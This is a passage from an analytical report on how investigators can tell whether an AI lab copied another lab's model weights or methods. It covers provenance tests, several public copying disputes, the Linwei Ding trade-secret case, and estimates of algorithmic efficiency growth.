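Thakur and Khoury also compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models. Two lightly modified descendants scored above 0.99, and Code Llama, after much more training, scored 0.336. The seven unrelated models scored close to zero, all below 0.00005 according to the text, although a table gives one of them 0.0004. But the formal guarantee depends on how many unrelated models are compared, and with seven it is only a p-value of at most 1/8. The practical case depends on the size of the gap between related and unrelated models. The distillation result comes from only a handful of very small models.

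The score is also the same whichever model comes first in the comparison, so it shows shared ancestry but not who copied whom. An investigator would need release dates or other records to determine that.

All of these tests require both sets of weights. An American lab that keeps its weights secret could still test any Chinese model whose weights are public, provided the two designs are similar enough to compare. Outsiders could not check the result unless the American lab gave them access to its model. If the Chinese lab kept its model private or sold access only over the internet, nobody outside that lab could compare the weights.

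### Working from answers alone

When the suspect's weights are out of reach, investigators have to work from its replies. Nikolić and colleagues send two models the same short, random prompts and count how often they produce the same next token:

μ = matching tokens / number of prompts

No value of μ proves descent, so the researchers also measure how well the suspect matches a set of control models. They conclude that the suspect derives from the candidate parent only if μ is significantly higher than the match with every control, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

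They tried this on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct. With more prompts, it found more of the derived models, but a smaller share of its positive results were correct because it started to pick up real similarities between models with no common ancestry. The choice of controls mattered even more. In the more varied of their two benchmarks, with four controls picked at random, fewer than 10% of the positive results were correct.

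Kuditipudi and colleagues use the order of the training data, which avoids the problem of choosing controls. They test whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to passages from late in the source model's training than to passages from early in it. Some passages are easier for any model to predict, so they subtract an independent model's log-probability for each passage from the suspect's and correlate the difference with the passage's position in the training run.

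An independent lab might have trained on all the same documents, but nothing would make its model favour the ones that came late in another lab's random shuffle. The rate at which independent models would show this pattern by chance is therefore known exactly. The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them detectable. The standard error is about 1/√n, so a correlation of 0.01 over a million passages is 10 standard errors from zero.

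The researchers tested about 40 derivatives of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and in all but six cases the p-value was 10^-8 or lower. They also found strong evidence that the documentation of a popular research model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, names the wrong version of its training data.

The test requires access to the ordered training data, which hardly any frontier lab publishes. A source lab could run the test privately using its own records. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a lab wanting outside confirmation could disclose the order of only part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles. The test works best with the probabilities the suspect model assigns to each token, but the tester can estimate them from ordinary replies.

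They also tried to identify a model from text it had already generated. One version needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another could work with a few hundred, but the source lab had to repeat the last part of its training several times with the data in a different order.

Stemma needs the least from the suspect model, only its answers to multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues start with 3,000 questions. They keep those that the source model confidently gets wrong, whatever the order of the options, and that unrelated models rarely answer with the same wrong option. The suspect answers each of the final 40 questions four times, with the options in a different order each time.

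In a trial on 56 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers compared 770 pairs. With a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 1% of the unrelated pairs, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related ones. The figure rose to 93.5% in another trial, where they varied the suspect models' instructions and settings. At the same false-alarm rate, Nikolić and colleagues' method found only 19.4% in the main trial, but it found 81.6% when the researchers sent every model the prompts in the same plain format. A method that works well in the laboratory may therefore do poorly on a commercial product that adds hidden instructions to each question.

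Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high. Suppose someone tests 100 models and one of them is a copy. On average, Stemma would flag 0.88 true copies and 0.99 models that aren't copies, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues advise against using a score as the only basis for an accusation. Their definition of a related model also includes distilled ones, so a positive result would not show whether a rival had taken the weights or trained on the original model's answers.

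A suspect model may also have more than one ancestor, if a lab has built on a model that was itself a derivative. The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly picks out the candidate that most resembles the suspect until the remaining ones look equally distant. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it found both in 96% of cases and named 2.1 models on average. The benchmark included no models larger than 3 billion parameters.

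| Test | What the investigator needs | Largest model tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both sets of weights | 70 billion parameters | All 69 related pairs among 210 found |
| AWM | Both sets of weights | 70 billion | All 150 pairs classified correctly |
| Thakur and Khoury | Both sets of weights, similar designs | 8 billion | Descendants separated from distilled models |
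| Nikolić and colleagues | Replies, control models | 4 billion | 80–90% of derived models found |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Replies, the source's ordered training data | 12 billion | p-value of 10^-8 or lower in all but six cases |
| Stemma | Replies, the source's answer probabilities | 14 billion | 87.8% found at 1% false alarms |

None of the results come from frontier-scale models, and Kimi K3 is 40 times the size of the largest model in the table. Size alone should not be a problem for the tests that compare weights, since more weights make a coincidental match less likely. The tests that use replies are less certain to work, because frontier models go through much more reinforcement learning, which changes how they answer, and the most capable ones make fewer mistakes on ordinary exam questions. An investigator would need harder questions and a new measurement of how often unrelated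 frontier models give the same wrong answers.

### Hidden traits and shared starting points

An experiment in *Subliminal Learning* supports the idea that the starting weights matter. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that broke a strict format, so that nothing about owls could remain, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time after it.

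The student generally picked up the trait from the teacher's number sequences only when both models came from the same base model. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message about owls, because any capable student should have been able to learn from one.

A short calculation explains why a common starting point makes a difference. Suppose both models begin with weights θ, and the teacher's training has changed its weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the student's training examples change when the weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

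ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. To see whether this is in the teacher's direction, take its dot product with Δ. The result is η|JΔ|², which is never negative. So whatever the examples are about, imitating the teacher moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst leaves it no closer. If the two models start from unrelated weights, the teacher is no longer a small step away and the argument fails.

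The calculation applies to small steps, and real training takes many, so it explains the result but doesn't guarantee it in every case. In principle, the effect could help show that one model descends from another. If a rival's model picked up one of the source model's quirks from data unrelated to that quirk, that would suggest a common base. In practice, an investigator would have to know what the rival had trained on and rule out ordinary distillation, which can pass on visible habits between models with different bases.

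### Three disputes

Most public accusations of copying have concerned open-weight models, which anyone may download, subject to conditions on their use. Zeng and colleagues cite Llama3-V as one of the controversies that made reliable tests necessary. A small team with links to Stanford released the model, which could interpret both images and text, as its own work in May 2024. In early June, a complaint on the software site GitHub accused the team of taking it from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model by developers connected with Tsinghua University in Beijing.

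Llama3-V and MiniCPM had nearly identical code and structure, but the strongest evidence of copying was that both could read ancient Chinese characters from a collection of bamboo strips at Tsinghua. They also made similar mistakes in reading them. The MiniCPM developers had scanned and labelled the images and had not published them, so an independent team would have had almost no way to give its model this skill. Two of the Llama3-V developers apologised and withdrew the model.

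The accusation against Huawei a year later was much less clear. On 30 June 2025, the company released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, an anonymous account called HonestAGI published an analysis on GitHub alleging an "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, Reuters reported. HonestAGI found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention parameters, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the technology site TMTPost. HonestAGI also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code.

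Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge on 5 July. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the lab said that its model was not made by further training another company's model and was the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab said it had followed the relevant standards in referring to open-source code. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder noted that an archived copy remained.

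The copyright notice is evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which is common and often lawful, but it isn't evidence about whether Huawei copied the weights. The correlation compares the distributions of the attention parameters. A distribution doesn't show which weight has which value, which is most of what makes a set of weights distinctive. Unrelated models with similar designs might well have similar distributions, so a correlation of 0.927 means little without a base rate from many such pairs. Both models' weights are public, and comparing them directly, using a method already tested on unrelated models, would be far more informative than the correlation or the denial.

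The third dispute ended within a week because the accused company opened its records. The South Korean start-up Upstage had built Solar Open 100B for a government programme that required participants to train their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, the head of a competing start-up alleged that Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* names the accuser as Seok-Hyeon Ko. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the main evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters.

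That number sounds damning, but LayerNorm parameters are a poor place to look for ancestry. They are multipliers that keep the signals inside a network at a suitable size, and developers normally start them all at 1 instead of at random values. Suppose two models' multipliers are completely independent but have the same average, m, and the same standard deviation, s. Their expected cosine similarity is roughly

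m² / (m² + s²)

If s is 18% of m, this comes to 0.968. So if Ko's figure was a cosine similarity, the usual measure for such comparisons, two unrelated models could produce it simply because their multipliers are all positive and fairly close together. Subtracting the average first would remove this effect. Thakur and Khoury discard the part of each block that all trained models share for much the same reason.

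Upstage replied on 2 January with a public session in Seoul. Digital Today reports that Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed about 70 people from industry and government the training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training). About 2,000 more people watched online. Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the dispute had ended by 6 January, with an apology and a technical verification.

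Training records are a strong defence against a claim of copying because a model that starts from random numbers has a recognisable early history. At first it treats every token as about equally likely, so its average error, in the units developers use, is about the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size, or 11.9 for 150,000 tokens. The error then falls steeply as the model learns common words and grammar. A model that starts from someone else's finished weights begins with a much lower error. A lab could invent a log, but faking a series of checkpoints would be much harder, because outsiders can run them and see whether the model's abilities and weights develop gradually from a random start.

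Such records also show how many tokens a lab trained on and roughly how much compute it used, so outsiders could use them to check whether the lab was as efficient as it appears. Many labs treat this information as a trade secret, so a refusal to publish it is not a sign of guilt. A lab could instead let an independent inspector examine the checkpoints privately, if it had kept them.

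## What stolen methods predict about compute

A rival lab that steals methods instead of weights still has to train a model, and it needs the compute for the entire final training run. The stolen methods give it more capability per operation and let it skip some of the experiments and failed runs that come before.

### An upper bound on apparent efficiency

In the worked example, the rival's best unaided model has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the rival obtains all of the source lab's methods and uses them equally well, its efficiency rises from 3 to 9, and its largest run, of 10^26 FLOP, gives

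E = 9 × 10^26

With the stolen methods, the rival's effective compute is 9 × 10^26 FLOP, three times its unaided level and a tenth of the source lab's 9 × 10^27. The source lab started with a thirtyfold lead, a factor of 3 from methods and a factor of 10 from compute, and the theft removes only the factor of 3. To match the source lab's model, the rival would need 10^27 FLOP, as much as the source lab spent, which would take its 32,000 H100s 900 days.

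An outsider who knows the size of the rival's run will calculate an apparent efficiency of 9. The size of the run doesn't change this figure, because E/C equals A. Stolen methods alone therefore cannot raise a rival's apparent efficiency above the source lab's, although stolen weights can.

| What the rival uses | Its training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute of its best model | Apparent efficiency |
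|---|---|---|---|
| Its own methods | 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 |
| Stolen methods | 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 9 |
| Stolen weights, heavily adapted | 10^25 | 9 × 10^27 | 900 |

Stealing only some of the methods raises the rival's efficiency by less. If the source lab's lead comes from six techniques that each multiply efficiency by 1.2, and the rival gets three of them, the rival's efficiency rises to about 5.2.

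The bound is more useful for ruling out an explanation than for confirming one. If a rival had an apparent efficiency of 90 and the estimate of its compute was sound, stolen methods could not fully explain that efficiency. An apparent efficiency of 6 or 9 would be consistent with stolen methods, but also with the rival's own good research.

### What each kind of method would change

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort algorithmic insights into three classes by whether they improve training, post-training or inference. The classes affect different parts of a lab's compute.

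Stolen training methods make the whole training run more efficient. The rival still uses its chips as heavily as before, and the only visible change is a better model than expected for the compute used.

Post-training methods can greatly improve a model's capability without a new pretraining run. A rival could apply one to a model it had already trained, perhaps within weeks. The biggest recent example is the move to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this improved capability as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, although the models cost much more to run. An outsider who counted only pretraining would see a tenfold gain that seemed to take no extra compute. The source lab's efficiency would be overstated in the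 same way, so the bound still holds if the outsider measures both labs by the same rule.

Some inference methods reduce the compute a finished model uses per answer. They don't change training efficiency, but they can free chips for training. If a lab uses half its chips to serve customers and half to train, a stolen technique that halves the compute per answer frees a quarter of all its chips, and its training compute can rise by 50%. Outsiders might notice lower prices, or more customers than the lab's chips seem able to handle. Other inference methods improve a model's answers and raise its test scores by using more compute per question, which makes its training look more efficient than it was.

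Some of these changes are easier to detect than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast the idea of reasoning models, which any user could notice, with a training trick that leaves no obvious sign outside the lab.

### Where the bound gives way

The calculation assumes that the rival knows nothing useful that the source lab doesn't. If the rival has its own technique that multiplies efficiency by 1.5, and that technique works alongside the stolen ones, the rival's efficiency will be 13.5.

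A rival could also combine methods from several labs. For example, two labs might each have an efficiency of 9, with a factor of 3 from methods they share and another factor of 3 from their own private methods. A rival that stole from both might hope for an efficiency of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

A rival that stole both labs' private methods would probably gain less than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from several improvements to small language models, first separately and then together. The baseline was an LSTM, the type of network used before the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual one was 7.9-fold, or about two-thirds as much on a logarithmic scale. If the two labs' methods overlapped to the same extent, the rival's efficiency would be about 13. A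 result from tiny models is weak evidence about the secrets of frontier labs, but techniques that partly solve the same problem are bound to add less in combination. Stealing from several labs could make a rival somewhat more efficient than the best of them, but a tenfold advantage seems implausible.

Gains that depend on scale usually put a small rival at a further disadvantage. In the same experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 training budgets and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, two changes whose value grows with compute.

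Their largest model had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long. An earlier statistical analysis of published models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that such scale-dependent gains were negligible. But compute budgets grew steadily over the years it covered, so it is hard to separate the effect of newer methods from that of larger runs. Controlled experiments avoid that problem, so they are better evidence on the narrow question of whether a method's value can grow with scale.

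If the source lab's methods gain a factor of 1.26 with every tenfold increase in compute, as in the earlier example of unequal improvement rates, an efficiency of 9 at 10^27 FLOP becomes about 7.1 at 10^26. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, which in the notation used here is

E = min(A, C) × C

with A and C in suitable units. Under this formula, better methods are of no use to a lab until it has the compute to exploit them. If the source lab has just enough compute to use its methods fully, a rival with the same methods and a tenth of the compute reaches only a hundredth of its effective compute. Nobody has shown that real methods are this biased towards large runs, but the formula shows how little a theft could be worth to a lab with few chips.

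Some methods might instead work best in small runs. A rival that stole one could then look more efficient than the source lab's flagship model. The fair comparison is with the source lab's efficiency on a run the same size as the rival's.

A lab's models differ in how efficiently they use compute, even at the same size. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the training compute of 809 models released up to March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. After allowing for developer and release period, they found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th.

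If that spread is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation is a factor of about 4.3, which is larger than the rival's threefold gain from the theft. To detect that gain at two standard errors, an outsider would need about 14 of the rival's models from before the theft and 14 from after it. Flagship models probably vary less, since the sample includes small and specialised models and relies on a single exam. Even so, a single model is poor evidence for or against stolen methods, whether it is unusually good or a few times as efficient as the source lab's average.

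### Experiments that the rival can skip

Final training runs take up a small part of a lab's research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated this share for three companies. Their figure for OpenAI comes from an earlier estimate by their research group, Epoch AI. Their figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) are based on spending that the companies disclosed before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026.

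| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Other research spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The last column is calculated from the share f as (1 − f)/f. It covers experiments, the production of artificial training data, and models that the company never released.

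A lab that already knows which methods work should need less compute for experiments. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small trial, so discovering it may take large ones. For a rival with few chips, the source lab's records of what worked and what failed at full scale might be more useful than the techniques themselves.

The lab can also use the saving to do a larger final run. In a year, the rival's 32,000 H100s can do about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If only 10% of that goes into final runs, the largest possible run is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If stolen methods let the lab raise the share to 25%, it can do the full 10^26 FLOP run. The larger run multiplies its effective compute by 2.5, on top of the factor of 3 from better methods. The apparent efficiency is still 9, because the larger run's compute is also in the denominator.

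This is only true if outsiders divide by the compute of the final run. If they divide by all of a lab's research compute, a source lab that puts a tenth of it into the final run has used 10^28 FLOP, which gives an efficiency of 0.9. A rival with stolen methods that uses as much compute for experiments as for its final run has used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which gives 4.5. The rival seems five times as efficient as the lab it copied. Comparisons based on annual spending or total chips can therefore make a follower look exceptionally efficient when it has only skipped the search for methods.

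Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to put a larger share of their spending into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and it may be weaker than it looks in the table. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share falls to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on video. All the figures are also in dollars, and chips tend to be idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the final run's share of operations is probably higher.

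### A later gain that lasts longer

A thief who steals weights may have a working model within weeks. Stolen training methods take longer to help, because the rival has to build them into its own software and then complete at least one training run. The largest run in the example takes 90 days. If the source lab's effective compute grows ninefold a year, as assumed earlier, it rises by a factor of 1.7 in that time, so the tenfold gap grows to about seventeenfold by the time the rival's new model is ready. Post-training methods can help sooner, since the rival can try them on a model it already has.

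Stolen methods also improve the models the rival trains later, whereas stolen weights would lead to a plateau. If the rival's own research continues at the old pace, its progress stays a factor of 3 above its previous path. At ninefold growth a year, that factor is worth six months, so the rival would go from about 19 months behind the source lab to about 13, not counting the delay for training.

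Stolen methods should improve a rival's small models as well as its large ones, and possibly sooner, because a cautious lab would test an unfamiliar method on a small run first. Improvement across a lab's range of models is therefore better explained by new methods than by one stolen set of weights. How many models improve will depend on what the rival took. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that some innovations are specific to one firm's combination of models, hardware and surrounding software. A rival that uses different chips might gain little from those.

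Demand for chips should also stay high. A weight thief mainly needs chips for inference, but a methods thief still needs them for training, and each training chip is now three times as useful to it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a thief without enough compute, data or engineers might sell a stolen method to someone better equipped, or use it to close one gap in capability. Chip purchases alone are weak evidence of which theft took place, since the same chips can be used for training and inference. A large cluster that spends months on a single training run would be more informative, if outsiders could observe it.

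### Why copied methods do not close a tenfold gap

*Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 essay also from Epoch AI, examines whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by copying their innovations. A tenfold gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The gap may have changed since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and growing fourfold a year.

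Epoch AI's answer is "probably not", for several reasons. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need about three months for a training run, plus time to work out which details matter, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so whatever they learn from the leaders has not removed the need to experiment. Large labs also learn from smaller ones by reading their papers and studying their open models, and researchers move in both directions. If a method helps every lab equally, it does not narrow a tenfold gap in compute.

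The essay is about ordinary copying. A thief gives nothing back to the source lab, so the argument about ideas travelling both ways is much weaker for theft. A thorough theft could also save the rival more experiments than rumours and papers do. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on how the rival learned the methods. A rival with a tenth of the source lab's compute would need methods ten times as good to make up the difference, and it can't steal those from the source lab.

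Mertens and colleagues provide some independent support, attributing 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier to training compute. Below the frontier, methods matter much more, and some developers can reach a given score with far less compute than others. Stolen methods should therefore help a rival most with small, cheap models, and least with the flagship models it would need to match the leaders. Their data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new, so the balance between compute and methods may have shifted since.

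### The same pattern without a theft

E = A × C does not depend on how a lab got its methods. The rival's efficiency rises in the same way whether it steals them, hires a researcher who knows them, reads about them, works them out from an open model or rediscovers them. In each case, it still needs a training run, can skip some experiments, and cannot exceed the source lab with those methods alone.

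These routes are common. Epoch AI lists gossip between researchers, moves from one lab to another, and reconstruction from public information. It also describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's success shows others that something is possible, so they put more effort into it. Within seven months, a small academic team with only a general outline of the design came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. On one measure of accuracy, the team's version scored about 80 and the original about 90.

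Speed is not a reliable sign of theft either. Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the approach about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If the rumour is true, a good lab can sometimes work out a method from a public hint faster than a thief could train a large model with a stolen method.

The traits described in the previous section don't help much here, because a model trained from scratch with stolen methods contains no stolen weights. If the rival publishes its model, outsiders can study the design, and an unusual choice would be suspicious if it also appeared in the victim's model and had no technical purpose. Most training methods leave nothing so specific in the finished model, so proof that a lab stole them has to come from files, access records and witnesses.

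### The Linwei Ding case

At least one theft of AI know-how has gone through a criminal trial. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, took confidential files between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). The files described Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, the network cards that link them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The government counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Only some of this was legally secret. The defence argued that the jury had not found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets proven, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support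 of new trial* (2026).

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities with ties to Ding. Ding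 is appealing his conviction.

The theft has had no reported effect on anyone's AI capability, and no model or product based on the files has come to light. Ding had told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large models. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

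One would expect this result from a thief who lacked the means to use what he took. Zhisuan was a new company, and designs for custom chips are of little use to someone who cannot get them manufactured. American prosecutors also charged Ding in March 2024, only three months after he downloaded the files to his own computer. The case is weak evidence about what an established lab with thousands of chips could do with stolen methods. It does show that a theft can be large enough to convict someone without improving any model's capability, so the lack of a visible jump is not good evidence that a lab's secrets are safe.

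Ding's files also differed from the methods in the worked example. Most concerned infrastructure, which gets more operations out of the same chips and so raises C instead of A.

Stolen networking designs and software could still mislead an outsider about a rival's efficiency. The worked example assumes that an H100 sustains about 40% of its theoretical peak speed. For the Chinese companies' pretraining, Denain and Wu assume 15–35%, partly because the versions of the chip sold in China have slower connections. At 20%, the rival's 32,000 chips would do only 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the stolen designs and software raised the figure to 40%, the rival's training compute would double with no new chips. An outsider who still assumed 20% would calculate twice the true efficiency. If the rival had also stolen the source lab's training methods, its efficiency would then appear to be 18, double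 the bound, when it was really 9.

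## What independent progress predicts, and the case of DeepSeek

A rival lab that steals nothing still gets more efficient, because its staff find better methods and read about other people's. Most labs improve this way most of the time, so anyone who attributes a lab's results to theft has to show that theft explains them better than ordinary research does.

If a lab relies on ordinary research, its efficiency should mostly improve gradually. With one small discovery every two months, each worth Amodei's common multiplier of 1.2, it could triple its efficiency in a year. If it released a flagship model every six months, each would be about 1.7 times as efficient as the last, and no single technique would account for much of the gain. One of Amodei's rare tenfold multipliers would break this pattern, because it equals about two years of progress at that rate.

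The scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured suggest that progress could be steady for a different reason, because a lab keeps benefiting from old inventions as its compute grows. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, which could make efficiency rise steadily even in a year when nobody invented anything important.

Compute grows quickly across the industry but in steps at each lab. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A single lab gets much of its share when a new data centre opens, and the largest sites take about two years to build, so outsiders can track some of this growth in advance. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and that Huawei's data centre in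 Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of that, or about 105,000. If the rival in the worked example moved into a site the size of Huawei's, it could finish its 90-day run in under a month, or do a run three times as large. Its next model might improve sharply with no change in methods, and anyone who had followed the construction would expect this, though rented or smuggled chips are harder to see.

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as assumed earlier, a flagship model has three times the effective compute of one released six months before. Stolen methods also gave the rival a factor of 3, so from outside, a complete theft of methods could look like an ordinary release that arrived six months early. Stolen weights gave the rival a factor of at least 30.

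### How fast methods improve

Estimates of the yearly growth in efficiency vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers are measuring different things.

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of how quickly the pretraining compute needed for a given level of prediction error fell between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead combines many tests into one capability score, and its main method gives about sixfold a year. The researchers also compared individual models directly and found reductions of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but they consider that method quite unreliable.

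*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, compares three estimates of how quickly the compute or cost needed for a given capability falls. They imply similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, but they measure different things. The first is the pretraining figure above. The second is Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, which seems to include cheaper hardware. Epoch AI finds that chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, and dividing that out of Amodei's figure leaves about 2.7-fold a year. The third comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracks the price of running open models and corrects it for falling hardware prices. This measures inference costs, and a lab can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

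Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2 and 50. Its author has doubts about so high a number. Nearly six years separate OpenAI's GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so tenfold growth would imply a millionfold gain between two models whose designs are not that different. He thinks better training data explains much of the gain, along with methods that work better at scale. A simpler comparison gives a lower rate of 2 to 5 times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on the MMLU exam.

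| Estimate | What it measures | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining compute for a given prediction error | 3× (1.5 to 64) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining compute for a given benchmark score | 6× (2 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | All training compute, including post-training | 10× (2 to 50) |
| Amodei | Cost of training, apparently with hardware gains | About 4× |
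| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running open models, corrected for hardware | About 3× |

### Catching up is faster than leading

None of these rates quite fits a lab that is behind. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an American institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, distinguishes frontier progress from catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the extent to which better methods help the leading labs reach capabilities that nobody has had before. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after the first lab reaches it.

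To measure catch-up, the post's author chose several capability levels and, for each, listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line through those models gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach that level. For 2023 to 2025, the median was 16-fold and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold reduction the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

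Followers can copy ideas and train on text that the leader's model generated. But some of the measured catch-up is only a difference between labs. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, an xAI model of similar ability, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Grok 4 probably used an unusual amount of compute for its ability, since a fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

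In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic raised the same objection about two other models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. When the author removed both and reran the analysis, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44, so those two models were not the main cause. Other problems are that developers may tune later models to the tests, and that reasoning models use extra inference compute that the method does not count. The results for single capability levels range from 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold.

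Catch-up is probably several times faster than the standard threefold figure, though the exact rate is uncertain. A lab that matches a year-old model with a tenth of the compute may therefore not be unusual. However, the catch-up rate may overstate independent progress, because it includes any gains that labs in the sample made through distillation or theft.

### How long the rival needs without a theft

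In the worked example, the unaided rival has to raise its effective compute thirtyfold, from 3 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^27, to match the source lab's model. If its compute stays constant and its efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the time it needs is

t = ln 30 / ln g

At threefold growth per year, closing that gap takes 3.1 years. Stolen methods reduce the gap to tenfold, which takes 2.1 years to close. The theft therefore saves one year, which is how long the rival would have needed to raise its efficiency from 3 to 9 by itself.

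| Yearly growth in efficiency | Without theft | With stolen methods | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4.9 years | 3.3 years | 1.6 years |
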